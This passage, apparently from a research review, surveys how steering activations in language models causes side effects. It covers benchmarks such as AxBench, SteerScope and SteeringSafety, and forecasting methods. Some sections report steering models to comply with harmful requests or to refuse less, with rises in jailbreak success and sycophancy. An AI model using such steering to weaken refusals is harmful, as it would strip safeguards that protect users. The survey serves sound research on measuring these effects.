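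Nobody can list all of a model's features, so the program uses activations recorded on ordinary text in place of f. It then penalizes changes along directions that the model uses a lot.

The remedy, COAST, works because many different activations can have the same alignment with the target. If the target direction is the north pole of a sphere, all activations with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it lie on one line of latitude. Plain rotation moves the activation to the nearest point on that line. COAST starts there and moves along the line to the point that causes the least damage.

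In a three-dimensional example, the target is (0, 0, 1), the original activation is (1, 0, 0), and the two other features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8).

| | Steered activation | Change in first feature | Change in second feature | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rotation | 0.8, 0, 0.6 | −0.20 | +0.48 | 0.14 |
| Another point on the same latitude | 0.69, −0.4, 0.6 | −0.31 | +0.24 | 0.08 |

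The researchers tested COAST by steering four open models to comply with harmful requests and measuring their accuracy on six short benchmarks. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20 points higher than with plain vector addition. But plain rotation did almost as well as COAST. Averaged over all strengths, the two methods differed in any model by at most a third of a point in accuracy and about two points in compliance. Most of the gain over addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation at its original length, which plain rotation also does.

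The paper also reports that damage predicts lost accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5 14B. But the researchers varied the damage by changing the steering strength, so almost any measure that grows with strength would have correlated with the loss.

### From the first measurements to AxBench

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more careful about harmful requests. Vectors strong enough to improve safety also made the model's ordinary answers worse. In some cases it lost about one point on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The researchers compare this loss to halving the computation used in the model's original training.

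Their remedy was to train the model to ignore the vectors on harmless requests. They added a vector during training and penalized any difference from the original model's unsteered output. The vectors still worked on jailbreaks, because jailbreaks differ from the requests in the training data. The best version reduced successful jailbreaks by 44% and the MT-Bench score by only 1.5%. However, the method requires a training run, which changes the model's weights.

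Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, MMLU accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. Even within that range, features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Moving "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by 22 percentage points, while the immigration feature changed them by 4. A feature's label describes the texts in which it is active, and turning the feature up can have a different effect from the one the label suggests.

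Steering with either of two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories of the test with little or no loss of accuracy. In a small additional experiment, prompting had about as many off-target effects as steering with features.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompts and steering on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to get Gemma 2 2B and 9B to include each one in replies to unrelated requests. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

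overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A reply that scores 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, and one that covers the bridge well but ignores the request gets 0. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues picked the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Average overall score |
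|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, trained edits to activations at several layers | 0.741 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting won clearly, and its lead was larger on the 9B model. As strength increased, relevance fell for every steering method.

Later methods narrowed the gap with prompting. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders had performed poorly because their features were badly selected and labelled. When they chose features with a supervised method, sparse autoencoders came close to the low-rank adapter on the same benchmark, although the adapter had trailed prompting. The all-layer version of PSR, which imitates a prompt's effect on activations, did better still. In Yang and colleagues' test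 on Gemma 2 9B, it raised the overall score by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for a prompt.

A steered model can stay relevant and fluent while it gets worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak, so good results on relevance and fluency are not enough to show that steering is the better method.

### SteerScope

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, a suite of tests, to measure these other losses. They compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B: 19 that act on activations, two kinds of prompt, a low-rank adapter and full fine-tuning. As in AxBench, the goal was to get each of 500 concepts into replies to unrelated requests.

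Of the 15 metrics, one measures the concept and 11 measure side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, checkable instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, successful jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. The other three measure how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples.

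For each side effect, Yang and colleagues calculate

loss = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the scale

and reverse the sign where a lower score is better. The composite is the plain average of the eleven losses. A composite of 0.09 could mean that every test fell by 9 points out of 100, or that one test fell from a perfect score to zero and the rest stayed put.

They then plot the composite against the concept score, with one point for each strength. A good method's curve runs far to the right, toward more of the concept, while staying low. A prompt has no strength setting, so it appears as a single point. A steering method beats the prompt outright only if one of its points is both further right and lower.

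No activation method had such a point in either model. On most curves, damage increased with the concept score. At its chosen strength, all-layer PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points (out of 2) on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. It produced more of the concept than the main prompt did, but also more damage. Someone who needs a very strong effect might accept the extra damage.

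The second prompt in the comparison was blunter, a fixed sentence that told the model to bring in the concept even if it made no sense. On English requests to Gemma 2 9B, it raised the concept score by 1.45, compared with 1.41 for PSR and 1.08 for the main prompt. It also lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for PSR and 0.04 for the main prompt. The result for prompting therefore depends a lot on which prompt the researchers used as the baseline.

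Activation methods trained on examples by gradient descent generally did better than directions calculated from averages. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training uses feedback on the text a method produces, while averaging does not. But trained methods need more data. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, PSR improved the overall score by 0.63 on the 2B model and 0.91 on the 9B model, less than the gains of 0.79 and 1.06 from the prompt.

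### The same setting in other languages

Yang and colleagues also kept each method's strength fixed and gave the models requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each cell in this table of Gemma 2 2B results gives the change on English requests, followed by the average change in the other four languages. Changes are relative to the unsteered model in the same language, on a scale from 0 to 2.

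| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer, a network that writes vectors | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
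| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| FLAS, a trained controller | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |

In the other languages, the concept usually came through as strongly as in English, but the replies got worse. Relevance suffered more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect, and fluency suffered more for 9. Difference of means kept its full effect on the concept but did more than twice as much damage to the replies. A developer who launched in Korea and checked only the target behaviour would miss the drop in quality.

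### How far the SteerScope result reaches

The result depends little on weighting the eleven tests equally. Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no other method beat the main prompt on both measures. When they drew weights that put most of the emphasis on a few tests, the figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore find a steering method that suits them better than the prompt.

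Other limits are more serious. Both models are small and date from 2024. The single-layer methods all used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% through the 9B model. This probably lowered their scores on the 2B model, where difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20 in tests by Wu and colleagues.

GPT-4o-mini scored the replies for concept, relevance and fluency. In an earlier check for AxBench, five people each rated 30 replies, and the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58. The five people's ratings correlated with each other about as closely (0.57), so the scale itself seems vague.

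The task may matter most. Steering a model to mention a bridge in an answer about tax returns makes the answer less relevant almost by definition. Making replies politer doesn't have to make them less relevant, so the trade-off could be milder for tone than for topics.

### Changes in safety

SteerScope has no test for flattery, a side effect that a developer could easily miss. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for changes of this kind with five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered the models to refuse less, to make fewer false statements or to show less social bias, and then ran tests for everything else. Their measure of side effects is

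side effect = square root of the average squared change over all the other tests

Squaring the changes keeps a rise on one test from cancelling a fall on another. It also counts an accidental improvement as a side effect.

Steering changed reasoning by less than 2% on average. It had much larger effects on moral and political judgement and on social behaviours such as sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. Average changes in these areas exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models. The worst single drop in a social behaviour was 76%. A developer who checks a steered model only on exams such as MMLU is therefore testing one of the areas that steering harms least.

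The side effects were hard to predict from the behavior being steered. Weakening refusal usually made the models more sycophantic. It also made Llama much more biased but hardly increased bias in Qwen. Steering against false statements moved political answers to the left by up to 28% in Gemma and to the right by up to 25% in Llama. Siu and colleagues offer overlapping features as a possible explanation but say they haven't tested it.

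Two precautions reduced side effects. The standard setup discarded any setting that shifted the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a small amount, and dropping this filter often more than doubled the side effects. The other precaution was to steer only when a prompt resembled the intended kind, which changed the target behavior about as much as steering on every prompt. This failed for social bias because ordinary prompts were so similar to the bias questions that they triggered the steering.

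A better score on the target can be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in fine-tuned models. The aggregate score did not show this difference.

### Forecasting side effects

Testing every steering vector for every possible side effect takes a lot of computation, so it would help to predict which side effects to test for. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the other 66 in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour, they generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths, or about 128,000 replies per model. They limited the strengths to a range in which the text stayed coherent. A judge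 model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steerable behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007, so general disturbance can't explain the side effects. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering tended to make replies either longer and more elaborate or shorter and more clipped. For example, a vector for initiative also made replies explain more.

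Many effects were asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, as in this example.

The overlap between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so the simple account of overlap can't predict a positive effect one way and a negative one the other. Cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19% of the variation, and its best refinement explained 23%. A common safety check is to see whether a new vector is close to the refusal direction, but this closeness had no positive correlation with the vector's actual effect on refusal. Low similarity therefore doesn't show that a vector will leave refusal unchanged.

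Ong and colleagues do better by treating the behaviour that someone steers and the behaviour that changes differently:

predicted effect of steering A on B = (W × steering vector for A) · probe for B

The probe is a linear formula that uses activations four or five layers after the steered layer to estimate how much of behaviour B a reply contains. The matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer will affect activations in those later layers. Swapping A and B changes both the vector and the probe, so the two predictions can have opposite signs. Fitting the probe and W takes only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies.

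For the 10% of side effects that the forecasting method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It did worse at predicting size. A list of behaviours that are sensitive to almost any steering identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did, but compiling that list requires the measurements that the forecast is meant to make unnecessary.

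A forecast that is wrong about a quarter of the time can suggest which tests to run first, but it can't replace them. The measurements behind it also depend heavily on the judge model. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but when people rated replies for 15 prominent behaviours without knowing which replies were steered, their ordering matched the judge's on only four.

### Methods that adjust token scores

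Score-based methods have side effects too. Chat-based proxy tuning made answers more truthful but eventually less informative, and strong guidance produced junk text. But changing token scores can't directly push activations out of range, because it affects them only through the words the model writes.

Most other evidence concerns layer-contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores a model would give at an earlier layer from its final scores to bring out facts. The best-known example, *DoLa*, raised LLaMA 7B's score on one version of TruthfulQA from 25% to 35%, according to *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026). On another test of factual accuracy, contrastive methods generally helped, but some models, such as Gemma 2 2B, did worse than with ordinary generation.

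*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a harsher result, from a test that counts losses as well as gains. The researchers tried 24 settings on 200 questions that a model had answered confidently but wrongly and 200 it had answered confidently and correctly. Among settings that preserved at least 97% of the correct answers, the best corrected only two to four more answers than they spoiled. Without that requirement, one setting on an 8B Qwen model preserved 1% of the correct answers.

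These figures can't be compared with the SteerScope curves, because the models, targets and measures all differ. None of the main steering benchmarks tested logit bias, guidance or proxy tuning.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Fine-tuning | Activation steering | Token scores | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (Wu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Relevance and fluency |
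| SteeringSafety (Siu and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No | Safety, social behaviour, values, reasoning |
| SteerScope (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Eleven tests of quality, ability and safety |
| Cross-effects (Ong and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No | 66 other behaviours |

*CARE* (2025) includes a pilot study with a more useful design, which varies the strength of contrastive decoding, a score-based method, and examines both safety and reply quality. Extending this design to all the methods would be fairly simple on an open model. A researcher could find the strength at which guidance, proxy tuning and a steering vector each produce as much of the target as a good prompt does, then run the same side-effect tests on all four.
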